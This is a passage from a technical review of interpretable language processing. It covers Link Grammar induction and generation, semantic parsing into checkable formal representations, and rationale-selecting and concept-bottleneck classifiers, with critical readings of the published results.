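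Vepstas has a theory of why this method gives readable results and neural networks don't. A table of words and their disjuncts can be factored into a list of which words belong to which class, a small dense table of how the classes relate, and a list of the connectors behind each relation. Vepstas argues that neural networks capture the dense table but collapse the two lists, which are the parts people can read. The idea is attractive, but Vepstas admits that the theory behind most of the experimental results is "shaky or completely absent". If most neurons have one main meaning, as some researchers argued in 2026, networks also keep more readable structure than this theory suggests.

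The method's main practical problem was getting good parse trees. *Programmatic Link Grammar Induction for Unsupervised Language Learning*, by Glushchenko, Suarez, Kolonin and colleagues (2019), presented preliminary results on artificial and real text. In *Unsupervised Tokenization Learning*, Kolonin and Ramesh (2022) look back on that work and conclude that a program can learn a grammar from high-quality parses, but that the parses it produced without supervision were poor.

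In *On Unsupervised Training of Link Grammar Based Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2022) blames the reliance on pairs of words. Choosing the tree with the highest total attraction makes sense only if each word's probability depends solely on the word it is attached to. In "She ate a slice of cake", "cake" might be attached to "of", which is little help in predicting the next word. The whole chain "ate, slice, of" makes a food much more likely. Mikhaylovskiy would therefore condition each word on the full path from the root of the tree.

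This shows that the assumption is false, but it could still be a useful approximation, and Mikhaylovskiy's note contains no experiment. Kolonin and Ramesh report that trees built with contextual information from BERT were also poor. That suggests the problem isn't only a lack of context, although those trees were built by the same simple method. Comparing trees built from pair scores with trees built from path scores on the same text would help settle the matter.

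Goertzel, Suárez-Madrigal and Yu (2020) tried using the probabilities that a neural language model assigns to whole sentences to decide how to group words and form grammar rules. For example, if "mouse" can replace "cat" in many sentences without making them much less probable, the two words probably belong in the same class. They demonstrated this only as a proof of concept. Such a system would produce a readable grammar, but it would fall short of the research programme's own goal of transparent language acquisition, because nobody could tell why the neural model assigned one sentence a higher probability than another.

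### From grammar to tokens, and the workshops

Kolonin and Ramesh then turned to a more basic task, finding the words and punctuation marks in a stream of characters. Their program counts how many different characters follow or precede each character in the training text, a number they call transition freedom. Nearly anything can follow a space, for instance, while few letters follow "q". A sharp rise in transition freedom marks a boundary.

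They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the program's tokens that are correct with the share of the correct tokens that it found. On 100 test items about finance, the program scored 0.99 in English, 1.0 in Russian and 0.71 in Chinese, compared with 0.99, 0.94 and 0.83 for a method that used a ready-made word list. But when Kolonin and Ramesh removed the spaces between words in English and Russian, the program's scores fell to 0.42 and 0.26, while the word-list method scored 0.79 and 0.72. So the program had mostly learned that spaces and punctuation separate words. That is an achievement for a program with no prior knowledge of the language, but learning a grammar requires much more. They had also chosen the settings that worked best on the test items, though the two halves of the test set gave similar results. A sequel, *Self-tuning hyper-parameters for unsupervised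 cross-lingual tokenization* (2023), addresses how to choose the settings automatically.

Ramesh also used the hand-written English dictionary to divide unpunctuated text, such as the output of a speech recogniser, into sentences. One example is "tuna is a fish eagle is a bird dog is a mammal". In a 2021 talk, *Interpretable Natural Language Segmentation and Generation Using Link Grammar*, Ramesh reports that the program recovered 78 of 88 simple sentences exactly and seven of ten sentences from a novel. Two of the three rival tools found no boundaries because they look for punctuation. The third, a neural system, found one or two.

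That talk was part of the first workshop on interpretable natural language processing, held on 15 October 2021 at a conference on artificial general intelligence. By 2024, the workshops had moved from replacing neural networks towards explaining and checking them. In the programmes published by Aigents, the 2021 talks were largely about grammars and readable patterns, and grammar learning was still prominent in 2022, with talks by Vepstas, Mikhaylovskiy and Kolonin. The 2023 Aigents programme included a software library for explaining transformers and two projects that combined language models with logic. In *Приглашаем на воркшоп в рамках конференции AGI-2024*, a Russian invitation to the 2024 workshop, Kolonin (2024) announced talks on detecting hallucinations and on diagnosing distorted thinking from people's writing.

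The programme's home page, also from Aigents, lists the August 2025 workshop only as an open call. The page has no results from 2025 or 2026, and its newest paper is from 2021.

### How the Link Grammar generator works

Generation reverses the parser's task. The program starts with a set of words and looks for orders that the grammar permits. Vepstas (2020) had written a generator for OpenCog that joined words one at a time, like jigsaw pieces, and could make short sentences from simple vocabularies. Vepstas urged Kolonin and Ramesh to build on it, but they wanted a program in pure Java that could run inside Aigents' software on phones.

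Their generator first loads the dictionary. It replaces each macro with its full definition and stores every word with its disjuncts. If curly brackets mark an optional connector, the entry {C-} & (X+ or Y+) expands to four disjuncts: C- with X+, X+ alone, C- with Y+, and Y+ alone.

The user then supplies a list of words, such as "mom", "dad", "company", "wants", "join", "the" and "to". These seven words have 5,040 possible orders. The generator uses quick checks to discard many of them, such as orders whose first word can't link to anything on its right or whose last word can't link to anything on its left.

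For each remaining order, the generator checks whether neighbouring words can link by looking for a connector on the left word that matches one on the right. But neighbours don't always link. In "is a human", "is" and "a" both link to "human", not to each other. Ramesh and Kolonin wrote extra functions for such cases. The generator returns every order that passes, which in this example are "mom wants dad to join the company" and "dad wants mom to join the company".

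The neighbour test, as Ramesh and Kolonin describe it, is weaker than a full parse. Each pair in "the saw mom" passes, because "the" can link to the noun "saw" and the verb "saw" can link to the object "mom", but no single disjunct of "saw" allows both links. The extra functions may catch some such errors, but parsing each candidate would be more reliable. It would also produce a link diagram for every sentence, so a person could see in full why the program accepted it.

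### What the generator's tests measured

Ramesh and Kolonin tested whether the generator could rebuild sentences from their words. They ran it on 92 short sentences from a "small world" corpus, first with a learned grammar of 42 words and then with the full English dictionary. They also ran it with the full dictionary on 54 sentences from Lucy Maud Montgomery's novel *Anne's House of Dreams*.

| | Learned grammar, 92 short sentences | Full dictionary, same 92 sentences | Full dictionary, 54 sentences from a novel |
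|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original sentence | 62 | 8 | 1 |
| Several candidates, including the original | 30 | 57 | 53 |
| More than 25 candidates | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Reported accuracy | 100% | 70.7% | 100% |
| Highest possible accuracy with a random pick | 84% | 41% | 51% |

"Accuracy" here means the share of inputs for which the original appeared in a list of at most 25 candidates. The mom-and-dad example counts as a success, although picking one of its two sentences at random would give the wrong one half the time.

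The last row of the table is calculated from the published counts. A random pick from a list of two or more candidates is right at most half the time. With the full dictionary, the 92 short sentences would therefore give at most 8 + 57/2 correct picks, plus about one from the 27 longest lists, which is 41%. The figure would be lower if the lists had more than two candidates.

The learned grammar did best, but its test was easy. The grammar came from the same small corpus as the test sentences, so it contained almost no uses of a word beyond those needed to rebuild them. Ramesh and Kolonin also say that it was inferred from high-quality parses, which the unsupervised method could not reliably produce. The drop from 62 to 8 shows the effect of including all the other legal uses of the same words. A fuller description of English permits more sentences, which makes it harder to pick out the intended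 one.

Ramesh and Kolonin say that the novel's longer sentences led to many more candidates per input. But according to Ramesh's slides, none of those sentences produced more than 25 candidates, while 27 of the short sentences did with the same dictionary. The published results do not explain this discrepancy.

Ramesh and Kolonin conclude that their generator outperforms the transformer. They compared it with a modified transformer that learned to restore shuffled sentences. On the novel, the generator scored 0.652 on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences match the original, and the modified transformer scored 0.325. On the short sentences, the generator scored 0.999 with the full dictionary and 1.000 with the learned grammar, and the modified transformer scored 0.747.

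This comparison is weak evidence. Ramesh and Kolonin do not report the size of the baseline or what text they trained it on, so the low scores may reflect a small or poorly trained model. They also changed its training procedure, for example by removing the warm-up period, in which the learning steps gradually increase. They did not test a large pretrained model, which would have been a more relevant baseline even in 2021.

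Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. Word error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn a candidate into the original, divided by the number of words. Each candidate reorders the original's words, so replacing every word would always be enough, and the rate can't exceed 1. But Ramesh and Kolonin report averages of 3.713 and 5.976 for the full dictionary. They must have calculated something else, perhaps by comparing the whole list of candidates with the single original. On the short sentences, the baseline's rate of 3.114 was better than the generator's 3.713.

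No metric in the paper measures how many of the extra candidates are grammatical, which would have been the most direct test of a system meant to produce valid sentences.

### Choosing the sentence that somebody meant

A better grammar would not solve the mom-and-dad problem. As with the cat and the mouse, the rules rightly allow both sentences, and the list of words doesn't show who wants whom to join the company. Even a perfect language model would have to guess. Systems that generate text from data records avoid this problem when the record specifies who did what.

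Mikhaylovskiy proposes attaching probabilities to connectors, so that a generator starting from "cat" might choose "the" as its determiner 60% of the time and "a" 40% of the time. This would help in some cases. "Cat" is probably the subject of "caught" more often than "mouse" is, so such a grammar would tend to prefer "The cat caught a mouse". But it would prefer that sentence even when the mouse had caught the cat, so probabilities are a poor way to choose the intended sentence when a system has to report a surprising fact.

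To fix this, Ramesh and Kolonin propose using the surrounding text to determine each word's role and sense. This could be done readably within Link Grammar. If an earlier sentence established that mom was the one who wanted something, the program could delete the disjuncts that make "mom" an object, leaving only "mom wants dad to join the company." A person could then check which disjuncts the program had deleted and on what evidence.

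They have taken at most a first step towards this. In October 2021 they presented a "Contextual Generator", which *Unsupervised Context-Driven Question Answering Based on Link Grammar* (Ramesh and Kolonin, 2022) describes as an extension of the original program. It answers queries given as lists of seed words, and they tried it on the small corpus and on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a standard test. In their summary they promise grammatically valid answers, but such answers can still be wrong. Ramesh's workshop slides from the same week still list grammatical and semantic disambiguation under "Current & Future Work". Rerunning the 92 sentences with their context, and counting how often the program returns only the correct sentence, would show whether the remedy works.

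## Translating text into a meaning representation that can be checked

Semantic parsing translates text into a meaning representation, a formal expression such as a logical formula or a database query that a machine can execute. A grammatical analysis shows how the words of a question fit together, but a database can't run it. When a system answers a question by semantic parsing, the user gets both the answer and the expression that produced it.

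### One question, from words to answer

Designers first choose a formal language, with a list of symbols and a meaning for each. A translator turns each sentence into an expression in that language, and a checker confirms that the expression is well formed. A program then executes the expression and returns it with the answer.

Wahde and Virgolin (2021), in *The five Is*, a proposal for transparent conversational software, use the question "Which is the second largest city in France?" Suppose the database has five rows, with rounded populations inside the city limits:

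| City | Country | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Germany | 1,900,000 |
| Lyon | France | 520,000 |
| Marseille | France | 880,000 |
| Nice | France | 350,000 |
| Paris | France | 2,100,000 |

The formal language needs only four operations: find rows, sort them, pick one by its position, and read a value from it. A correct translation is:

```
French = find(country = France)
Ranked = sort(French, population, largest first)
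Chosen = pick(Ranked, 2)
Answer = read(Chosen, city)
```

The checker confirms that the table has these columns and that the populations are numbers. When the program runs, the first line drops Hamburg and the second puts the rest in the order Paris, Marseille, Lyon, Nice. The third line picks the row for Marseille, and the fourth returns its name.

If the program had "smallest first" instead of "largest first", it would still pass the check and run, but the order would be Nice, Lyon, Marseille, Paris, and the answer would be Lyon. Someone who knows little about France would have no reason to doubt it.

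Wahde and Virgolin made this mistake. Their published program sorts the cities in ascending order of population and takes the second, which gives the second smallest. The same sort appears in the explanation they want the system to generate and in their sample dialogue, where a person teaches it the procedure. They note that the same operations could answer "What is the second stop after this?" on a bus, where ascending order is correct. The mistake is easy to fix, and a close reading of the program's second line reveals it. But two experts wrote it out several times, so errors in a readable program can still go unnoticed.

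### When people build the translator by hand

In a hand-built system, people write the dictionary and rules that turn words into formal expressions, so an engineer can inspect both the translator and its output. One of the most ambitious examples is OntoSem, developed by researchers now at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. It interprets language for OntoAgent, their architecture for software agents that work alongside people.

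*LLMs as Knowledge Workers* (Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, 2026) describes the ontology and lexicon that OntoSem relies on. The ontology is a hierarchy of about 9,000 concepts, each of which passes its properties on to the concepts below it. The lexicon links about 30,000 English word senses to those concepts. Its entry for "bake", for instance, points to the concept PREPARE-FOOD and adds that the food is a baked good and the instrument is an oven. PREPARE-FOOD already specifies that a human does the preparing.

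These properties help to resolve ambiguity. In "The surgeon just started the operation", the last word could mean surgery or a military operation. The concept SURGERY lists a surgeon as its usual agent, so OntoSem can prefer that sense. McShane, English and Nirenburg (2022), in *Knowledge Engineering in the Long Game of Artificial Intelligence*, also give its output for "Yesterday Dr. Jones performed surgery on Mary Smith", which looks roughly like this:

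```
SURGERY-1
  AGENT   HUMAN-1  (title Dr., surname Jones)
  THEME   HUMAN-2  (first name Mary, surname Smith)
  TIME    one day before the statement
```

If the output made Mary Smith the surgeon, an engineer could check whether the entry for "perform surgery on" assigned the subject and object to the wrong roles.

However, not all of OntoSem is readable. *Hybrid Machine Learning/Knowledge Base Systems Learning through Natural Language Dialogue* (Nirenburg, Krishnaswamy and McShane) reports that machine-learned components do all the processing before the semantic stage. If one of them misidentifies the subject of a sentence, the semantic rules may work correctly and still produce a wrong meaning.

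Wahde and Virgolin propose a simpler design, built on five principles:

- **Interpretability:** the agent makes decisions with operations that people can understand, such as finding and sorting.
- **Inherent capability to explain:** each operation carries a description of itself, so the agent can explain an answer by listing the steps it executed.
- **Independent data:** facts are separate from procedures. A museum guide can move to another museum if someone replaces its facts.
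- **Interactive learning:** a person without programming skills can teach the agent a procedure in conversation.
- **Inquisitiveness:** the agent asks about gaps in its knowledge, such as whether Venus has moons, and stores nothing until the user confirms it.

They would allow a black box to interpret the user's words, as long as it maps them to one of a set of explicit "intention sentences". If none matches well, the agent tells the user that it may need clarification. A person can then follow everything after the choice of intention, but not the choice itself. Their position paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how well such an agent would perform.

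Hand-built translators have a serious coverage problem, which Lian and Forbus (2025) measured in *LLM-Augmented Symbolic NLU System for More Reliable Continuous Causal Statement Interpretation*. Their rule-based system, CNLU, reads sentences such as "More pollutants mean poorer air quality" and has to identify the quantities and whether each goes up or down. They compared it with Phi-4, a small language model, and with a hybrid in which Phi-4 simplified the sentences and helped add missing dictionary entries.

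| Score out of 100, on 81 sentences | Quantities found | Direction correct, if found | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNLU alone | 16.05 | 90.00 | 11.78 |
| Hybrid | 34.67 | 90.76 | 30.90 |
| Phi-4 alone | 89.86 | 95.21 | 87.88 |

The overall scores for CNLU and the hybrid look too low given the other columns and the published formula. But under that formula the overall score can't exceed the share of quantities found, so Phi-4 would still score highest. CNLU mostly failed by finding nothing, and was usually right about the direction of the quantities it did find. The simplification step also introduced errors. For example, CNLU could already handle "More people need more resources", but Phi-4 reworded it as "People that are more in number need more resources than people".

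Lian and Forbus still want to keep the symbolic parser. Phi-4 often used terms with no counterpart in their knowledge base, so their reasoning programs could not use its output directly. In one case, it combined water speed, erosion and water availability into a single quantity. They also suspect that Phi-4 saw the test sentences during training.

### When a language model does the translating

When a language model does the translation, a person can read the query but can't trace why the model wrote "smallest first". Two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and LINC, established the basic design, in which a language model writes logical formulas and a solver does the reasoning. Logic-LM returned the solver's error messages to the model so it could revise its formulas. LINC had the model produce several translations and took a majority vote.

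Current models almost always write formulas that a solver can parse. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) reports that its method, which builds each formula piece by piece, produced well-formed formulas about 99% of the time with its larger models. Determining how often the formulas have the right meaning is much harder.

First-order logic is a formal language that can express statements about "every" and "some". In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) investigated why GPT-4's scores for translating text into first-order logic differed between two studies. GPT-4 scored 52% in one study (62% when it saw examples first) and about 80% in the other, and both studies used poor measures.

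The study with the lower scores had GPT-4 translate a short story and a conclusion into logical formulas, then used a solver to test whether the conclusion followed. One mistranslated sentence could make the whole item fail. Wrong formulas could also give the right verdict, as Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. The study with the higher score ignored the difference between "every" and "some", so a formula about some country in the EU could get full marks for a sentence about every country in the EU.

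In their own test, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues gave each model a list of symbols with their meanings, then used a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference formula. GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and two Qwen3 models all translated single sentences well under these conditions.

This is good evidence that language models can handle the logic of a sentence, but the test supplied the vocabulary, so the models didn't have to choose it. The 2026 survey illustrates how much that choice matters with the sentence "Every student passed some exam". One formula treats exams as separate things that students pass. Another uses a single property, "passed some exam", so it can't express which exam a student passed. A third adds grades. All three are acceptable translations, but they support different follow-up questions.

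Error rates vary widely with the text and the method. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) reports 22 errors in a set of 1,018 translations, half of them harmless. But in *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 performed much worse on two hand-written datasets with varied wording and often implicit logic. According to the survey, one of these datasets, FOLIO, contains many ambiguous or incorrect reference formulas, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset.

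In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tried a harder and more realistic task. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into logic, using a fixed vocabulary for each area of law. They had no correct formulas to compare against, so they used a round trip in which the model translated its formula back into English and then translated that English into a new formula. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent.

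At first, the formulas matched for only 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. When they differed, a language model diagnosed which of the three translations was wrong, and the system redid it. After up to three repairs, the formulas matched for 79% to 95% of the rules.

These figures are not accuracy rates, because some repairs changed only the English version or the new formula and so produced a match without improving the original translation. The diagnoses were also unreliable. GPT-5.2 attributed the error to the initial translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules, largely because the prompt instructed it to examine that step first.

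As a separate check, Amrollahi and colleagues used a smaller model to compare each rule with its English back-translation. It flagged a change of meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of those whose formulas did not. A match is therefore some, but not strong, evidence of a good translation. The 16% is only a rough estimate of the error rate, because models like this one tend to rely on word overlap, the shortcut that the HANS test exposed.

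### What each check misses

**Type checking** confirms that every symbol exists and applies to the right kind of thing. It would reject a query for rows where the population is "France", but it would accept one that sorts "smallest first" even if that is the wrong order. *FMC* (2025), which translates competition math problems into the proof language Lean, similarly found that statements could pass Lean's checks and still lack a condition or have the wrong goal.

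**Paraphrasing the formula back to the user** would expose the faulty city program if the paraphrase reads "the second smallest city in France". A simple rule-based program can produce such a paraphrase, because translating logic into English is much easier than translating English into logic. A language model would write more fluently, but it might guess what the user meant and write "second largest" instead.

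The user also has to compare the paraphrase with the original question. *LOGICPO* (2025) automates this by measuring how similar the two texts are, but such a measure would probably give "second largest" and "second smallest" a high similarity score. The round trip through a solver is more exact, but it compares formulas only with each other. If the model drops a condition when it translates a traffic rule into a formula, the English version and the new formula will lack that condition too, so the two formulas will match.

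**Comparing several translations** helps when their errors are independent. If each of three translations independently has a 20% chance of containing the same mistake, the chance that at least two contain it is $3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3$, or about 10%. If they all go wrong for the same reason, such as a missing symbol, the chance stays at 20%. Brunello and colleagues found that different families of models tend to make different errors, so combining several models should help more than using one model repeatedly.

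**Asking the user to choose** is the best check for genuine ambiguity. "Every student passed some exam" might mean that they all passed the same exam, or only that each passed at least one. If Ana passed only maths and Ben passed only history, the sentence is false on the first reading and true on the second. A solver can find cases like this. One method in the 2026 survey gives them to a language model to help it choose between two formulas, and a system could also show them to the user. Asking the user fails if the correct reading isn't among the options or the system doesn't detect the ambiguity. It also quickly becomes tiring, since a sentence with three independent two-way ambiguities has eight readings.

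The harm from an undetected mistranslation depends on how the translation is used. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), a language model translates the steps of a proof about a computer program into logic. Manual inspection showed that the model sometimes left out a condition established earlier, such as a limit on a variable. These mistakes can make the system waste time on errors that don't exist, but they don't make it accept a false result. When a system translates a question into a database query, the answer usually goes straight to the user with no such protection.

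### Vague words, missing words and implied meaning

"Second largest city" is ambiguous. Marseille has the second largest population within city limits, but Lyon has a larger metropolitan population. The faulty program's answer would therefore pass a test that used metropolitan populations. A precise formula can settle the question only if its symbols are precisely defined, and the column label "population" doesn't specify which boundary was used.

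The formal language often has no symbol for what a text means. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring reasons why no repair method worked on 26 of the Texas rules: missing symbols, nested conditions, exceptions, and numerical limits that depended on something else. OntoSem also lacks symbols, on a smaller scale. Given nine sentences about replacing a fuse on a ship, it lacked six words, including "fuse", and the right senses of two more.

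Nirenburg and colleagues had Claude 4.5 fill these gaps. It proposed nine dictionary entries and two new concepts, all of which passed an automatic check for consistency with the ontology. The researchers rightly argue that this is stricter than checking whether code runs, since code can run and still do the wrong thing. But passing the consistency check doesn't guarantee that an entry is correct. The new entry for "fuse" pointed to the concept for a circuit breaker, and the new concept for a power panel listed circuit breakers and a door as its parts, with no separate mention of fuses. The difference matters for these instructions because a blown fuse needs replacing, while a circuit breaker can be reset.

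Pragmatic meaning, what a speaker is trying to do with a sentence, is also difficult to represent. McShane and colleagues give the example "I need to know who came", which is a question in the form of a statement. A literal translation would record that the speaker has a need, and the system would never look up the answer. OntoAgent's designers handle this by writing entries that link particular phrasings to concepts such as requesting information, which works for phrasings that someone has thought to include. The ontology also records what usually happens next, so the agent expects a reply but can make sense of a laugh.

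Defenders of hand-built knowledge accept that it is expensive. Nirenburg and colleagues argue that this is the main problem for knowledge-based AI, as trust is for generative AI, and that language models can now reduce the cost by drafting entries for people to validate. If an engineer corrects the entry for one sense of "fuse", the correction applies to every later sentence that uses the word in that sense. Nobody can repair a language model this precisely. Wahde and Virgolin add that an agent needs only the operations its task requires. Like Rudin, they see no fundamental reason why interpretability should reduce performance.

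That reply is convincing for a bus timetable, where a short list of operations and intentions might cover nearly everything passengers ask, but less so for unrestricted text, given how far CNLU trailed a small language model even with that model's help. Nirenburg and colleagues tested their approach on a single short text and did not measure its accuracy at scale or the labour it saved. A useful next experiment would give two teams the same number of hours, one to validate dictionary entries and the other to check a language model's queries, and then compare how many mistranslations each system makes on new text.

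## Classifying text through selected evidence or named concepts

Many systems only have to label a text, for example as urgent or routine, and don't need to translate it into logic. A list of weighted words is a readable way to do this, but weighting words individually misses negation, context and paraphrase. Researchers have therefore tried to keep a neural network's accuracy while basing its decision on something a person can read. In one design, the network picks out a few words and decides from those alone. In another, it scores the text on named concepts and computes the label from the scores.

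### Selecting a rationale

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the word-selecting design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. One network, the selector, takes in the whole text and marks some of its words. A second network, the predictor, receives only the marked words, called the rationale, and outputs the label. The training data contain no examples of good rationales. Instead, the two networks train together to minimise one cost:

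$$\text{cost} = (\hat{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $y$ is the correct label as a number, $\hat{y}$ is the predictor's output, and $z_t$ is 1 if the selector marks word $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. The first term penalises wrong predictions, so the rationale has to contain enough information to predict the label. The second penalises every marked word, and the third penalises every switch between marked and unmarked words, which favours a phrase over scattered words.

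Suppose a tenant writes "Hello again, I can smell gas in the hall, thanks", and the correct label is urgent, or 1. With invented predictions, $\lambda_1 = 0.02$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.03$, the costs are:

| Marked words | Prediction | Squared error | Length penalty | Scatter penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole message | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "smell gas" | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
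| "smell", "hall" | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| None | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

"Smell gas" has the lowest loss of these selections. Training can't compare every selection this way, because a text of 145 words, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, has $2^{145}$ possible selections. The selector therefore outputs probabilities, and training uses a sample of selections.

They tested the method on beer reviews, in which people rate a beer's appearance, smell and palate separately. When the system predicted the appearance rating, it marked about 14% of the words, and 96% of those were in sentences that annotators had labeled as about appearance. An attention model reached 81%. For palate, the figures were 80% and 65%. The selector had clearly learned to find the right topic. But this measure counts any word in the right sentence as correct, even "the", so it doesn't show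 that the marked words were good reasons for the rating.

### How the selection can become a code

The design guarantees that the predictor receives only marked words. But the selector processes the whole text, so it can predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which the selector marks the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. In the gas message, it would mark "Hello" to signal "urgent". If the predictor has learned this code and outputs 0.99, the loss is 0.0001 + 0.02 + 0.03, or about 0.05. That is less than half the loss for "smell gas", so the training objective favours the code.

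Such codes also appear in practice. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a positive beer review that the system labelled correctly while marking only a full stop as evidence. They chose this example for its clarity, so it does not show how common the problem is.

To fix this, the 2019 paper adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the unmarked words. Training penalises the selector when this network does nearly as well as the predictor. If the selector marks only "Hello", the remaining words still include "smell gas", so the penalty applies. The paper proves that the best solution to this three-way game has rationales that are sufficient, short and reasonably complete, but training may not find that solution. A long text may also contain more good evidence than a short rationale can hold.

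Liu and colleagues argue that the selector can create a false pattern even when the original data have none. For example, full stops may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, but if the selector happens to mark them more often in positive ones, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of praise. Training then rewards the selector for marking more of them. To test this, they marked about 10% of each review at random and trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to new reviews, so the predictor may have mostly memorised its training set.

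Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an attacker, a network that looks for words in each review that will push the predictor towards the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of praise, the attacker can select one in a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative. Real evidence should be harder to exploit, since a negative beer review contains few phrases that praise the beer. The method outperformed other recent rationale systems on six text datasets, but it has not yet been tested for long. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work arguing that some previous remedies could not rule out the problem.

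Even without a code, the two networks are hard to train together. The selector needs a competent predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma and trains a small model on a larger one's rationales and predictions. Criticism of a television adaptation in one film review had misled the small model, and this training corrected the mistake. But if the larger model used a code, the small one could learn that too.

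### Giving every word a score

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, do without a selector. They modify a pretrained language model so that its output is exactly the sum of one contribution from each token. An ordinary network layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant. Those constants affect the output but don't belong to any word, so word scores alone can't fully account for the prediction. A B-cos layer has no constant and computes

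$$\text{output} = \hat{w}^{T}x \times |\cos(x,\hat{w})|^{B-1}$$

where $x$ is the input, $\hat{w}$ is a list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the two align. With $B = 1.5$, a cosine of 0.9 keeps 95% of the product $\hat{w}^{T}x$, while a cosine of 0.1 keeps only 32%. This pushes the weights to match patterns that matter for the task. For any particular text, all the layers together amount to a single set of weights, which gives each token's contribution.

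Compared with an ordinary BERT, accuracy fell by about one percentage point on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews it fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, although additional pretraining brought it back up to 91.8%. The explanations scored better than those from six post-hoc methods on tests that erase the highlighted words. Five annotators also found them easier to understand than explanations from the three post-hoc methods they saw, and agreed with them more.

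The scores show how much each word contributed, but not why. "Gas" might contribute a lot in one message and nothing in another, because the weights depend on the whole text. Strong alignment can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. In the hate-speech data, 49% of test posts containing the word "black" were labeled toxic. An ordinary BERT flagged 53% of these posts, the B-cos version with $B = 1.5$ flagged 57%, and one with $B = 2.5$ flagged 74%. Wang and colleagues point out, though, that accurate word scores make this problem easier for an auditor to spot.

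### From text to concepts to a label

When a classifier highlights words, the reader still has to work out how they bear on the decision. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts the label from named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) define it as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ scores the input on concepts that people have chosen and $f$ computes the label from those scores alone. They used it on images to predict the severity of arthritis from concepts such as bone spurs, and a bird's species from its markings, but the design also works for text.

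Suppose the housing association chooses three concepts, and a tenant writes, "The boiler is off again and the baby's room is freezing, but I know you're busy so tomorrow is fine." The model multiplies the message's score on each concept by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 1. It labels the message urgent if the total is above zero.

| Invented concept | Weight | Model's score | Contribution | Corrected score | New contribution |
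|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heating | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Vulnerable person at home | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Tenant says it can wait | −2.0 | 0.8 | −1.6 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Constant | | | −1.0 | | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.5, routine** | | **0.7, urgent** |

A supervisor can see that the model missed the baby, change that score to 1.0 and get a new label. The correction applies only to this message, because it doesn't retrain the part of the model that scores concepts. That part is usually an ordinary neural network, so the supervisor can't tell why it missed the baby. Changing a weight, by contrast, affects every later message. If the association decides that a tenant's politeness should never delay a repair, it can set the third weight to zero.

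### When a score carries more than its name

Whether a correction like this works depends on how the developers trained the model. In independent training, $g$ learns to match people's concept labels, and $f$ separately learns to predict the final label from the correct concept values. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$\text{label error} + \lambda \times \text{concept error}$$

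With a small $\lambda$, the concept scores can drift from their meanings during training if that improves the predicted labels. A sequential method instead trains $g$ first, then trains $f$ on $g$'s imperfect scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) explains that this avoids a weakness of independent training, in which $f$ learns from perfect scores but receives imperfect ones in use.

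In Koh and colleagues' tests on bird photographs, an ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for a jointly trained bottleneck and 24.0% for an independently trained one. On the arthritis X-rays, all three types of bottleneck did slightly better than the ordinary network, probably because the concepts were the ones radiologists already used to grade the disease. How much accuracy a bottleneck loses therefore depends heavily on the task.

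Joint training had a hidden advantage on the bird task because Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01, which left a lot of room for concept leakage. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name doesn't describe. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested for it by giving models only one concept at a time. The jointly trained models predicted the label better than the true value of that concept allowed, so the score had to contain other information.

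Leakage can make a correction dangerous. The housing association's model has no concept for gas, so joint training might raise the "vulnerable person" score whenever a message mentions gas. A healthy adult's report of a gas leak could then score 0.9 on that concept and 0 on the others, for a total of 1.35 − 1 = 0.35, which the model would classify as urgent. If a supervisor who knows the tenant corrects the score to 0, the total falls to −1 and the model classifies the gas leak as a routine repair.

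Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure of leakage from earlier work:

$$\text{leakage} = \max\left(0, \frac{I(\hat{c};y) - I(c;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

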